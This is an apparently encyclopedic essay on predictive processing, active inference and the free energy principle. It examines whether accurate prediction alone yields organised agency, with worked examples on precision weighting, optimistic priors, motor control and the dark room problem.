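# Predictive processing and whether accurate prediction produces organised agency

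## Predictive processing and the claim that accurate prediction produces agency

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind according to which the brain mainly works to predict its own sensory input. The brain uses a model of the world and the body to anticipate sensory signals, and responds to whatever it failed to anticipate. In the nineteenth century, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as an unconscious inference from effects on the nerves to their outside causes. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small artificial neural network that processed images by predicting its input, and in the following decade the neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the scheme a general statistical form. Friston and others then extended it from perception to action, which raises the question of whether a system that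 predicts accurately enough would, for that reason alone, have purposes and pursue them coherently.

No single text defines predictive processing. In their primer *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features of the theory, treat seven as necessary, and warn that not even the contributors to their own collection accept all twelve. The seven include a hierarchy of predictions, the weighting of prediction errors by their reliability, and the use of action to make sensory input match the brain's predictions.

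### Models, errors and precision

Perception must infer causes from their effects, and the same effect can have many causes. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye. It is easier to predict what signal a guessed cause would produce. A generative model is a system's internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce its sensory input. It contains a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before any signal arrives, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each signal given a particular cause. Prediction error is the difference between the input the system predicted and the input it received.

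Wiese and Metzinger illustrate the procedure with a teacher who finds an insulting note on his desk, written in blue fountain-pen ink. Three students own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher guesses that student A wrote the note, has A copy it out, and compares the two inks. If they differ, he moves on to B. The copied note is his prediction, and the difference in ink is the prediction error. The brain's task is harder because its input has too many possible causes to try one by one, and those causes keep changing. An error that only ruled out one cause would be of little use to it. In the mathematical versions of the theory, errors have a size and a sign, which the system uses to adjust its estimate bit by bit.

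Each of the model's many layers predicts the activity of the layer below, and only what the prediction missed travels upward. Low layers deal with fine, fast-changing detail and high layers with more lasting things such as objects and scenes. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022), a review of the mathematics and the experiments, describes the result that first drew wide attention to this arrangement. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a bar of light ends just outside the patch of the visual field they cover, and stay quiet when the bar continues. A simple feature detector could not do this, since it has no information about what lies outside its patch. In Rao and Ballard's network, a higher layer predicted that the bar would continue, and the simulated cell fired when the bar stopped short. This shows that top-down prediction can produce the response, but not that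 the cortex produces it that way.

How much a prediction error changes an expectation depends on the precision of the prediction and of the signal. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it sets how much weight each one gets. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 24. If the expectation has a variance of 4 and the thermometer a variance of 1, their precisions are 0.25 and 1, and the best estimate is 23.2 degrees. If the variances are swapped, the best estimate is 20.8. The error is 4 degrees in both cases, but it shifts the estimate by 3.2 degrees in the first and only 0.8 in the second. Many proponents identify attention with this adjustment of weights, so that attending to a sound means treating the errors it causes as reliable.

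### Two ways to remove an error

A system can remove a prediction error by changing its model so that the prediction fits the input, which is called perceptual inference. It can also act to make the input fit the prediction, and the theory that action works this way is called active inference. Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, calls these two options "passive" and "active", and adds that higher-level predictions about the best way to reduce the error determine which one occurs.

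*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* gives an example that involves both action and a change of model. A person wakes in a dark bedroom and seems to see a sinister figure. Given the hypothesis that a figure is there, the person predicts that the light will reveal who it is, and switches it on. The light reveals an untidy chair. Only a change of model can now remove the prediction error, and the person comes to see a chair instead of a figure.

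In the blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes reaching for a cup of coffee while sitting at a keyboard. His brain has a true hypothesis that his hand is near the keyboard and a false one that it is on the cup. He reaches when his brain gives less and less weight to the signals that report where his hand is. It then begins to favour the false hypothesis, and moving his hand makes that hypothesis true. On this account, the brain needs no separate motor command.

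Optimistic priors are predictions of favourable states that always resist revision, so action has to make them true. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) gives the example of core body temperature, which in humans has to stay between roughly 36.5 and 37.5 °C. When a person grows cold, the prediction stays the same, and shivering or walking to a radiator brings the body back to the predicted temperature.

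### Variational free energy

Friston's mathematical version replaces prediction error with a more general quantity, variational free energy, which one can write as

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The generative model is p, and the system's current estimate is q(s), a set of probabilities over the possible hidden states. The posterior, p(s|o), is the set of probabilities the system would have after the observation if it applied Bayes' rule to its model without error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So the first term measures how far the system's estimate is from the best estimate its model allows.

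The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation. It is large when the model gives the observation a low probability, whatever the hidden state. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office. Since the divergence cannot be negative, F is never less than the surprise, which is why the literature calls F an upper bound on surprise.

In an example with invented numbers, the person in the dark bedroom gives a chair a prior probability of 0.9 and an intruder 0.1. A chair would produce the dark upright shape with probability 0.2, an intruder with probability 0.6. The shape then has an overall probability of 0.24 under the model, which is a surprise of 1.43, and Bayes' rule makes the chair 75% likely. If the person's estimate is fifty-fifty instead, its divergence from the Bayesian answer is 0.14, and F, the surprise plus the divergence, is 1.57. Moving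 the estimate to 75% removes the divergence and lowers F to 1.43, the minimum for this shape under the current model. Learning can lower F further by changing the model. If experience teaches the person that the chair looks like that in the dark with probability 0.6, the overall probability of the shape rises to 0.6, and F can fall to 0.51.

Lowering F therefore improves the fit by moving the estimate closer to what the model implies and by revising the model to give a higher probability to what actually happened. Action lowers F by replacing o with an observation to which the model already assigns a high probability. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* accordingly treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same quantity. Every term in the formula concerns probability, and none marks an outcome as good or bad, so any role for value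 must come from which outcomes p makes likely.

F is useful because computing the surprise directly would require a system to add up the probability of the observation over every possible hidden state, which is infeasible for a rich model. F can be rearranged as the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s) under the system's own estimate, so computing it requires only that estimate and the generative model. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes it as a tractable proxy for a surprise that organisms cannot know. Millidge and colleagues derive the link back to prediction error. If the model's probabilities follow bell curves and the estimate is a single best guess, F reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus terms for the variances. Without assumptions of this kind, reducing free energy need not be the same as reducing prediction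 error.

### Three theories of different scope

Writers often conflate predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle. Predictive processing holds that brains mainly work to reduce precision-weighted prediction error. Active inference is about action, but Friston and his colleagues often use the name for perception and action together. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* follows that usage, treating perception, learning, cognition and action as forms of inference. In newer versions of active inference, the agent compares policies (possible courses of action) by their expected free energy, a score that combines distance from preferred outcomes with expected uncertainty.

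The free energy principle has by far the broadest scope. Friston claims that any system that keeps its organisation over time can be described as minimising free energy. Wiese and Metzinger explain the reasoning with a fish. A fish can survive in only a few of the situations it could be in, so an observer will nearly always find a living fish in water. Being out of water is, in the technical sense, surprising for a fish, and a fish that stays alive has kept its surprise low. It cannot compute that surprise, but it can reduce free energy, which depends only on its senses and its internal model.

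Several older ideas are closely related to these three. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) distinguishes the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the very general conjecture that the brain performs Bayesian inference, from variational inference, a family of algorithms for approximating such inference, and from predictive coding, the theory that a hierarchy performing gradient descent on its prediction errors drives brain activity. It also points out that the free energy principle can motivate predictive coding but is compatible with many other schemes. The presence or absence of prediction errors in the visual cortex is therefore only weak evidence for or against the principle. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) set out to separate the predictions unique to the principle from those it shares with related theories, because the overlap makes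 it easy to credit one theory with another's successes.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) note in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that the mathematics of the free energy principle covers any plausible biological system, "whether brain, bacterium or birch tree", and that each behaves as though it had a predictive model and acted to improve the fit. If a birch tree minimises free energy, then minimising free energy is not enough to make something an agent in any demanding sense. Deriving agency from prediction therefore requires something narrower than the principle, such as a model with a certain depth or accuracy.

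### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The usual explanation of action combines beliefs and desires. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the tin. If she finds the tin empty, she should drop the belief, because a belief should match the world. She still wants coffee and may go to the shop, because satisfying a desire means changing the world to match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and say that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction and desires a world-to-mind direction. On this belief-desire model, neither state alone explains the walk to the kitchen. Without the desire, she would have no reason to get up even if she knew about the tin, and without any belief about where to find coffee, she would have no idea where to go.

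Yon and colleagues find the same division in the sciences of behaviour. Economic models of choice separate probabilities from utilities, and psychological models of goal-directed action separate what an animal has learned about an action's results from how much it values those results.

Many defenders of predictive processing replace beliefs and desires with a single kind of state, the prediction. Kiverstein and colleagues model the desire for a morning coffee as a prediction of a future in which one is already drinking it. The missing coffee causes prediction errors, and the brain predicts the movements that usually end with a full cup, which brings those movements about. Whether a prediction works as a belief or as a desire then depends on how the system removes the error, and to a large extent on precision. One difficulty is that a person who wants coffee needs to register that she has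 none while still aiming to have some. A separate belief and desire can do this easily, but a single prediction would have to change to fit the evidence and stay fixed despite it at the same time. A defender therefore has to assign the two jobs to different predictions or to different levels of the hierarchy.

### What "accurate" and "organised agency" can mean

"Accurate" may mean only that predictions match the input. The word has a similar technical use in the mathematics, where Millidge and colleagues split F into a complexity term, which penalises estimates that stray far from the prior, and an accuracy term, which rewards estimates under which the observation was likely. Predictions can match the input and still be seriously wrong about its source, as when the sinister figure accounted for the dark shape well enough but no figure was there. Hohwy also warns in the post about overfitting,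 where a model with too many adjustable parts fits the data it has already met but fails on new data.

A more demanding sense requires the model to match the structure of the world, including what causes what. This matters mainly when a system intervenes in the world rather than only observing it. A falling barometer predicts storms well, and a system that has recorded enough readings may forecast the weather accurately. But if its model leaves open whether the barometer causes the storm, the system cannot predict whether holding the needle in place would prevent the storm.

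In a third sense, a model is accurate if it is good enough to act on. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the example of the tick, which lets go of its plant when it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. The tick's model describes the forest very poorly, but it gets the tick fed often enough. A model can only be good enough for some goal, such as feeding or escaping, so an argument about the origin of agency that infers goals from accuracy in this sense is circular.

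In active inference, an accurate prediction can result from action. Friston, Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo distinguish a descriptive side of a good fit between model and world from a prescriptive one, in a passage quoted in a 2026 review of their book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. The model may fit because it explains the sensations that arrive, or because the creature has brought about the sensations it prefers. For example, a person who predicts that she will soon have eaten, and then cooks, makes her own prediction correct. The accuracy of her prediction results from her agency, so it can hardly be the source of that agency.

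Organised agency also covers several abilities. The least demanding is acting for ends, which means choosing an action because of the outcome it leads to, and choosing another when the first stops leading there. The second is ranking ends consistently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea acts for ends each time she chooses, yet she would pay a small sum for each exchange and finish with the drink she started with. The third is keeping to plans over time, as when a person who decided in January to learn Spanish is still studying it in June, although on most evenings something else looked more attractive. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. An animal may seek food reliably without planning, and a person with consistent preferences may abandon every project within a week. Evidence that prediction produces goal-seeking is therefore not,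 by itself, evidence that it produces consistency or persistence.

### Three strengths of the claim

The mildest version of the claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that accurate prediction helps agency. An organism that foresees a drop in blood sugar can look for food before it grows weak, and one that predicts badly will waste effort whatever its goals are.

A stronger claim is that an agent could not pursue its ends successfully in a changing world without a reasonably accurate model of it. How plausible this is depends on what "accurate" means, since the tick survives with a model that matches very little of the world's structure. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that accuracy is enough to produce agency.

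The sufficiency claim is that an accurate enough predictive model produces organised agency by itself. A weather-forecasting program appears to be a counterexample, since it predicts well but does not try to bring about any particular weather. A defender can reply that the program has no means of acting on the weather, so the fair test is a system that predicts well, can act, and still pursues nothing. The claim also depends on what "by itself" includes. A system with optimistic priors will act, but those priors are false when it acts, as the hypothesis that the hand was on the cup was false, and the system moves because it does not correct them. If such priors count as part of "the predictive model", the sufficiency claim is easier to defend, but agency then depends less on accuracy.

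Few authors say outright that accurate prediction is sufficient for agency. Readers more often infer it from slogans. Hohwy ends his post by saying that "prediction error minimization is all the brain ever does", and his *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* presents the free energy principle as an attempt to explain everything about the mind, though one that is "hostage to empirical fortune". These are claims about which process runs in the brain. They do not imply that accurate prediction would give purposes to a system that started without any expectations about its own condition. When a commenter objected that actions chosen only to reduce prediction error need not serve survival, Hohwy conceded that action was among the most severe obstacles. He answered that a creature minimises error relative to the states it expects to be in, and that those states define what kind of creature it is,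 so the expectations are in place before prediction starts.

Andy Clark, another philosopher who has done much to popularise the theory, has been more cautious about its reach. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), he doubted that anyone yet knew how far prediction extends into the structures below the cortex, which control a large share of biological responses. He thought even the cortex might sometimes use simple feedforward shortcuts, and he left open whether the whole brain works by prediction or whether prediction is one of many methods it uses.

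## Theory: the argument that prediction alone can explain action

Defenders of the sufficiency claim have to show that predictions can fill the roles usually given to motor commands, goals and desires. Their account of motor commands is the most detailed, and it relies on predictions, signals from the body and reflexes. They then extend this account to desires and long-term aims.

### How a prediction moves an arm

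Suppose a man has his arm resting on a table and is about to reach for a shelf. In active inference, the movement starts with a prediction of how the arm will feel as it reaches the shelf, through proprioception, the sense of muscle length and joint angle. A high-level prediction that his hand is at the shelf is translated, level by level, into predictions of the signals that particular muscles would send. These predictions travel down to the spinal cord, where they differ from the signals coming from the arm, which is still on the table, and this difference is a prediction error.

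The brain could remove this error by concluding that the arm is on the table, but then the arm would not move. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* explains that if the signals from the muscles arrived with too much precision, they would override the predictions that create the movement. The brain therefore gives less weight to the evidence that the arm is still, a process researchers call sensory attenuation. This preserves the prediction, and reflex arcs in the spinal cord cancel the error by contracting the man's muscles until their signals match it. A reflex arc is a short loop in which a sensor in a muscle excites the nerve cells that contract the muscle, as in the knee jerk. As the predicted position moves towards the shelf, the arm follows, and no error remains once the hand arrives.

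Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, express the scheme in two equations:

dμ/dt = Dμ − ∂F/∂μ

da/dt = −∂F/∂a

μ is the brain's estimate of the state of the body and the world, including how fast things are moving, and a is action. Dμ is the change the brain expects from the motion it has already estimated. The first equation keeps the estimate moving as expected while correcting it in the direction that lowers the free energy, F. The second changes action in the direction that lowers F. Action can lower F only by changing the sensory input. Neither equation has a separate term for reward, cost or a goal. The shelf appears only as a predicted position in the generative model that defines F.

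In the main rival theory, optimal motor control, the brain starts from a desired outcome and computes the commands that would produce it. This computation requires an inverse model, and it is hard because many combinations of muscle contractions would bring the hand to the same shelf. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, explain that in active inference the brain specifies only the sensations, and reflex arcs in the spinal cord determine the contractions. They also point out that in both theories the brain uses an internal model to predict the results of movement, and that both allow for sensory attenuation, though only active inference requires attenuation for movement to occur at all.

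There is good evidence that attenuation occurs. People can hardly tickle themselves. In the force-matching task, a person feels a push and then tries to reproduce it, either by pressing on themselves directly or by operating a robot. They press harder when they press directly, which suggests that the force they produce themselves feels weaker. A rival explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own commands, and this makes the expected push feel weaker. Brown and colleagues reply that people also feel an experimenter's touch less during a movement, and even up to 400 milliseconds before it begins, although the brain could not have predicted that touch from its own commands. This favours a general lowering of precision, but it does not show that people need the lowering in order to move, since attenuation might accompany movement for some other reason.

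If movements do need sensory attenuation, the claim that accurate prediction is enough to produce action has a problem. Brown and colleagues note that people with schizophrenia show less attenuation than other people and match forces more accurately. In the theory, someone who always gave full weight to reliable evidence about their own body could not start a movement, so acting requires a temporary loss of accuracy about the present.

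Yon and colleagues object that people do perceive their movements while making them. If something disturbs a reach halfway, the person sees this and corrects it, which should be difficult for a brain that has suspended perception of the arm until it arrives. Yon and colleagues trace the problem to precision, which is zero-sum in these models, so any extra weight on a prediction is taken from the evidence that could correct it. A defender can answer that the brain attenuates some signals and keeps others. Limanowski and colleagues report that people can deliberately shift weight between the seen and the felt position of a hand, depending on which matters for the task. Someone reaching could then discount signals from the muscles and still use vision to steer the arm. This is a reasonable answer for reaching. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the hierarchy may not separate beliefs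 from desires, but they deny that the whole hierarchy could do without the separation.

### Why the system acts instead of changing its mind

The same choice between revising and acting arises in the control of body temperature, where it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose the brain predicts 37 °C with a precision of 4, and the body's sensors report 35 °C with a precision of 1. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

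(4 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 5 = 36.6 °C

The estimate has moved only 0.4 degrees towards the sensors, so 1.6 of the original 2 degrees of error remain. The strong prediction keeps the estimate from moving further, so the remaining error will go away only if the body warms. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is (1 × 37 + 4 × 35) / 5 = 35.4 °C, which is 0.4 degrees from the reading, and the brain has largely accepted that the body is cold.

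Reflexes, however, respond to errors weighted by precision. The remaining sensory error is 1.6 degrees with a weight of 1 in the first case, and 0.4 degrees with a weight of 4 in the second. The weighted error is 1.6 in both, so the push towards action is the same. Turning down the body's signals protects the prediction but also weakens the error that should drive the reflex. *A Duet for one* addresses this by giving a high precision to the error sent out to the muscles, so that reflexes respond strongly, and a low precision to the error sent up to revise the brain's estimate. If the outgoing error in the first case had a precision of 4, the push would be 6.4 instead of 1.6, and the estimate would stay at 36.6 °C. *Autism, oxytocin and interoception* applies the same idea to the internal organs, where the responses include automatic ones such as narrowing the blood vessels in the skin.

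High precision slows the revision of a prior but does not prevent it. If the body stays at 35 °C and the brain treats each reading as new evidence, its estimate after n readings is (4 × 37 + n × 35) / (4 + n). That is 36 °C after four readings and 35.4 °C after sixteen. An ordinary learner would gradually come to expect 35 °C and stop shivering. An optimistic prior has to be exempt from this updating, so that the brain starts again from 37 °C however many lower readings it receives. Evolution could well have produced such an exemption, because animals that got used to being cold would have died. But the brain cannot have acquired it by predicting more accurately, because a better predictor of the cold body's temperature would have stopped expecting 37 °C.

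Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark describe in *Controlled Optimism* how a prediction can come to have high precision. Some predictions about the body's internal state have it from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, when people adopt goals and expectations from parents and peers. Habit is probably the most favourable case for the sufficiency claim. A woman who has run every morning for ten years can accurately predict that she will run tomorrow, and on this theory the high precision of that prediction helps to make her run. Her prediction is based on her past behaviour, and she does not seem to need a false belief about the present state of the world at that level. But habit cannot explain her first few runs, when her past behaviour gave her reason to predict that she would not run.

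### From movements to desires

In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), Clark left open whether desires could be predictions of this kind. Wanting play, novelty or pleasure might amount to predicting that they will come, or the theory might need a separate account of value and cost. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he defends the first option. He argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, some of which can bring about action, so one kind of state serves as both belief and desire.

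A student who wants to become a doctor will need years to satisfy that desire. She expects to qualify one day, to pass this summer's examination and to spend Tuesday evening in the library. Her expectation of qualifying affects her muscles only indirectly. It makes passing the examination more likely in her model, which makes going to the library more likely. On Tuesday evening, the prediction that she is walking there can engage her reflexes in the same way as the prediction that moved the man's arm. Clark thinks such webs of predictions give a potentially richer picture of agency and choice than a simple pairing of beliefs with desires.

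Friston presents the same move as a simplification. In a passage that Yon and colleagues quote, he writes that as prediction absorbs concepts from motor control to expected utility theory, "the landscape of explanations becomes progressively deserted", and he asks whether to celebrate or resist this. On this view, goals, drives and rewards are no longer separate parts of the mind. A hungry rat, for example, presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later.

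A cost function can be rewritten mathematically as a set of expectations. Engineers who want a robot arm to move smoothly can assign a cost to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and have the arm choose the lowest-cost movement. They can also give the arm expectations in which each movement has a probability proportional to e^(−cost), and have it make the most probable one. Three possible movements with costs of 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both methods select the same movement. Expectations can also describe a whole path, whereas a simple reward marks only its end. But the conversion does not make the computation easier. It also does not explain why smooth movements had the lower cost to begin with, because it only transfers the engineer's preference into the arm's expectations.

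Philosophers of action also want to know how a motivational state, such as an intention to pick up a cup, starts an action, guides it, and keeps it on course when conditions change. Predictive processing offers a mechanism for all three. The intention involves a prediction that the cup is, or soon will be, in the hand, held with such high precision that no realistic evidence could revise it. The brain always works to reduce prediction error, and it cannot reduce this error by revising the prediction. So, unlike an ordinary belief that there is a cup on the table, the prediction guarantees an attempt to move simply by persisting.

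The prediction guides the movement because it expands into detailed predictions of the sensations of a particular reach and grasp. To explain control, the account adds a second set of predictions, about the cup's position and width, and gives them low precision so that visual evidence can easily correct them. The hand can then follow the cup if someone nudges it. A footballer who scores one lucky penalty lacks this kind of control, which requires being able to repeat the action from different angles and distances. This explanation is more complete than many accounts of intention, which describe how the brain selects a movement but omit what triggers it. However, it takes the unrevisable prediction as given, so it explains how an intention moves the body but not why the person has that intention rather than another.

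On Clark's and Friston's views, and on this account of intention, predictions can therefore do everything desires do. None of the three shows that a system would acquire aims by becoming more accurate. The student's belief that she will qualify motivates her because she holds on to it, and it would motivate her in the same way if her chances were poor. *Born to Act* reports a further criticism, that active inference describes organisms as having beliefs but leaves out what it is to be moved by a desire.

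Much also depends on what sets the precision, a role Kiverstein and colleagues give partly to feeling. In their version, desires are "first priors", and affect helps to adjust the precision of other predictions to the situation, so a hungry person finds a bakery inviting in a way that someone who has just eaten does not. This makes the account more realistic, since the strength of a desire does vary with the state of the body. It also gives feeling a role that a record of past regularities could hardly fill alone.

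Junker argues that predictive processing has split into two theories with different accounts of motivation. Optimistic predictive processing reduces all desire-like states to belief-like ones. Preference predictive processing adds separate states that function as desires, and so resembles reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which have always kept beliefs and desires apart. Junker sees a dilemma between having few kinds of mental state and explaining agency completely. Only the optimistic theory could support the claim that prediction is enough by itself. Adopting the preference theory means accepting that a predictive model needs a supplement, even if both the model and the supplement consist of probabilities.

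### Intelligence as accurate prediction

Tjøstheim and Stephens argued in 2022 that intelligence in living things is, to a good approximation, accurate prediction. Their proposal comes closest to making accuracy itself the explanation. Part of their argument is that nerves and muscles take time to respond, so an animal that reacted only to what it currently sensed would always be late. A lion, for example, has to run to where the antelope will be. Animals that predict better get more food and suffer fewer injuries, so natural selection will tend to favour them.

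*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), which builds on this work, divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how well a prediction matches the world. Precision here is how specific the prediction is, not the inverse variance of the earlier examples. A lion that expects prey at a waterhole makes a true prediction if prey appears, and a more precise one if it expects antelope at dusk. General intelligence is the ability to recognise patterns, abstract from them and carry predictions over to new situations. New Caledonian crows, for instance, use and adapt tools in different environments.

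The argument from delay is convincing support for the claim that prediction helps agents, and perhaps for the claim that fast-moving animals could not do without it. It does not show that prediction alone can explain action, because the animals in the argument already need food and safety. A lion, an antelope and a zoologist might all predict with equal accuracy that the herd will reach the waterhole at dusk. Because they share this prediction, it cannot explain why the lion hides in the grass, the antelope keeps to the middle of the herd, and the zoologist sets up a camera.

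The 2025 paper itself moves away from the simpler formula, describing intelligent behaviour as adaptive control guided by accurate prediction. It says that "prediction alone is not sufficient", because an organism must also be able to apply what it has learned through a body that interacts with its surroundings. The paper calls this re-concretisation, which means turning an abstract lesson back into a concrete way of acting. For example, a crow that hides food from other crows under leaves in a forest may have only sand and straw on a riverbed. It has to recognise that the old goal still applies and find a new way to achieve it. In summer, when food is plentiful and theft is rarer, the goal itself may matter less.

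The paper treats this as a difference between organisms and current AI systems, including language models. Its definition of accuracy matters more for the sufficiency claim. The paper ties a prediction's accuracy to its usefulness for action, and holds that actions are appropriate only relative to an environment and to the agent's needs or goals. Accuracy defined this way already assumes needs or goals, so inferring goals from it is circular. The paper plausibly explains how an animal with needs becomes good at meeting them, but it doesn't explain the needs themselves. To explain those, defenders of the sufficiency claim have to draw on something else, usually the free energy principle.

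### The argument from persistence

The free energy principle is meant to explain why organisms have optimistic priors at all. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, sets out in full the reasoning behind the example of the fish in water. An animal can live only in certain states, and its nervous system has to estimate which states these are because it cannot read them off directly. If the estimate is accurate enough, the animal will stay alive by taking the estimated states as its priors and minimising free energy. To do this it must act, which requires at least an implicit model of how its actions change what it senses. The argument therefore infers what living things must do from the observation that they survive for long periods.

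Bruineberg uses the example of a hot shower to show how much this differs from ordinary inference. A person under scalding water has overwhelming evidence that the water is too hot, and any further test will confirm it. A brain that only inferred the causes of its input would correctly conclude this, and the person would get burnt. For the person to reach for the tap, the brain must treat the scalding as extremely improbable even while it is happening. Bruineberg compares such a brain to a "crooked scientist" who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world until the data agree. Perception can only make the brain more certain that the water is too hot, so the person has to escape by acting, guided by an optimistic model of how the animal will flourish.

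This explains well why a living thing should have priors that resist the evidence. But its premises, apart from the reference to a nervous system, apply to almost everything alive. A bacterium tumbles at random when it finds no useful trace of nutrients, and swims towards the source once it detects a rising concentration. A birch closes the pores in its leaves when water runs short. Both stay within the states in which they can live, but neither keeps to a plan, and we need not credit either with a consistent ranking of ends. The argument from persistence therefore does not solve the birch-tree problem.

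Another difficulty is specifying which states the organism expects. Bruineberg's probability distribution covers the states that an animal typically occupies and has to occupy, but these can differ. Someone with chronic back pain is in pain on most days. If her priors came from her typical states, she would expect the pain and have no reason to seek relief. If they include only the states that are good for her or that keep her alive, they already contain a standard of what is good for her, and her predictions lead her to seek relief because of that standard.

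People also act against their own survival. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention the hunger striker, and answer that no fixed hierarchy ranks one high-precision prediction above another, so a political commitment can outweigh the innate expectation of being fed. This accommodates the case, but the need to persist no longer explains why the commitment outweighs the expectation. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, suspects that the principle can avoid problems with motivation only by becoming a model so idealised that it is literally false of the world.

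Defenders have two main replies to the problem of bacteria and trees. The first is to accept the result and treat agency as a matter of degree, so that a bacterium is a very simple agent and a person a very elaborate one. This is a respectable position in biology, and it fits acting for ends, the least demanding of the three abilities that make up organised agency. But it doesn't explain the other two, consistent ranking and lasting plans, which would have to come from whatever was added between the bacterium and the person.

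The other reply is to specify what was added. Sims and Pezzulo, whose work the 2025 paper on adaptive control discusses, distinguish two modes of predictive control. In one, a system uses current feedback to update its model, which lowers variational free energy. In the other, it chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects, which lowers expected free energy. This second mode requires a model deep enough to represent situations that have not happened. The bacterium may need only the first mode, while a person planning a journey needs the second. Yon and colleagues would welcome a distinction of this kind, and think it would mean accepting a real break between systems that have predictions about the future, such as animals, and systems that do not, such as viruses.

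How far ahead a system's model looks distinguishes planners from birch trees, and this is the better of the two replies. But it makes the explanation depend on a particular kind of model, and a system can persist without having one. Looking further ahead also does not by itself determine which future to bring about. A chess commentator who could foresee the result of every possible move would still have to take a side before any move was the right one to play.

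## Theory: the dark room problem and the missing role of desire

Some critics of predictive processing argue that an animal acting only to reduce its prediction error would prefer whichever future was easiest to predict. It would find the nearest dark, silent room and stay there until it starved. Almost nothing changes in such a room, so the animal could predict darkness and silence and nearly always be right. Outside, it would meet weather, rivals and prey, and some of its predictions would fail. Real animals leave dark, quiet places to eat, play and explore, so the critics conclude that something besides prediction error must move them. Philosophers call this objection the dark room problem.

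The idea began as a description of the brain and later became an objection. Klein traces it to David Mumford, who wrote in 1992 that the cortex works toward perfect prediction of the world, and compared this state to nirvana, in which nothing surprises anyone. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark gives a bleaker version, in which a creature's "sad, simple predictions" of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true. Hunger can be as predictable as darkness, so an animal that correctly expected to grow hungrier every hour would make few errors about its stomach.

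### Surprise depends on the model

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton begins with someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch. He might decide that he is at an athletics meeting, but how much the scene surprises him, and so what would reduce his surprise, depends on the interpretation he arrived with. A theory that explains behaviour by the reduction of surprise therefore has to start from some interpretation.

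This leads to a dilemma. If theorists may give an agent any interpretation they like, they can always choose one under which its behaviour reduces surprise, and the theory becomes true by definition. If the agent has no interpretation and only counts how often each raw sensation occurs, it can best reduce surprise by shutting out sensation, so it ends up in the dark room.

Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. The entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), measures how varied they are, and it is very low in a dark room. The free energy principle instead concerns an agent's average surprise, H(s|m), which also depends on m, the model the agent uses to predict those sensations.

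An environment's entropy can differ widely from an animal's average surprise in it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an animal can meet either darkness or one of ten daylight scenes, and its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each daylight scene 0.099. A meadow that presents the ten scenes equally often has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, while a room that is always dark has an entropy of 0. But the animal's average surprise is 2.31 in the meadow and 4.61 in the room, so it should leave the room. A cave animal whose model gives darkness 0.99 and each daylight scene 0.001 has an average surprise of 0.01 in the room and 6.91 in the meadow, so it should stay. Friston points out that such animals exist and that evolution has fitted them to life in caves.

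This solves the problem only if the model stays the same while the animal sits in the dark. Suppose the daylight animal gives its expectations the weight of 100 past observations, one of darkness and 99 of daylight, and then observes darkness 900 times. An ordinary learner would then give darkness a probability of 0.90, and its surprise in the room would fall to 0.10. Each daylight scene would have a surprise of 4.62, so the animal would avoid the meadow. Friston says in the same conversation that an agent's priors belong to its model and change so as to lower free energy. His answer therefore needs optimistic priors that ordinary learning cannot change.

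Thornton's other argument concerns four imaginary robots that film football matches. Each one reduces surprise but calculates probabilities in its own way, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first bases its probabilities on light and solid objects, rates pink as slightly unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second uses only the statistics of the image, treats blobs as normal, and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world roughly as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. All four reduce surprise, so surprise reduction cannot explain why they behave differently.

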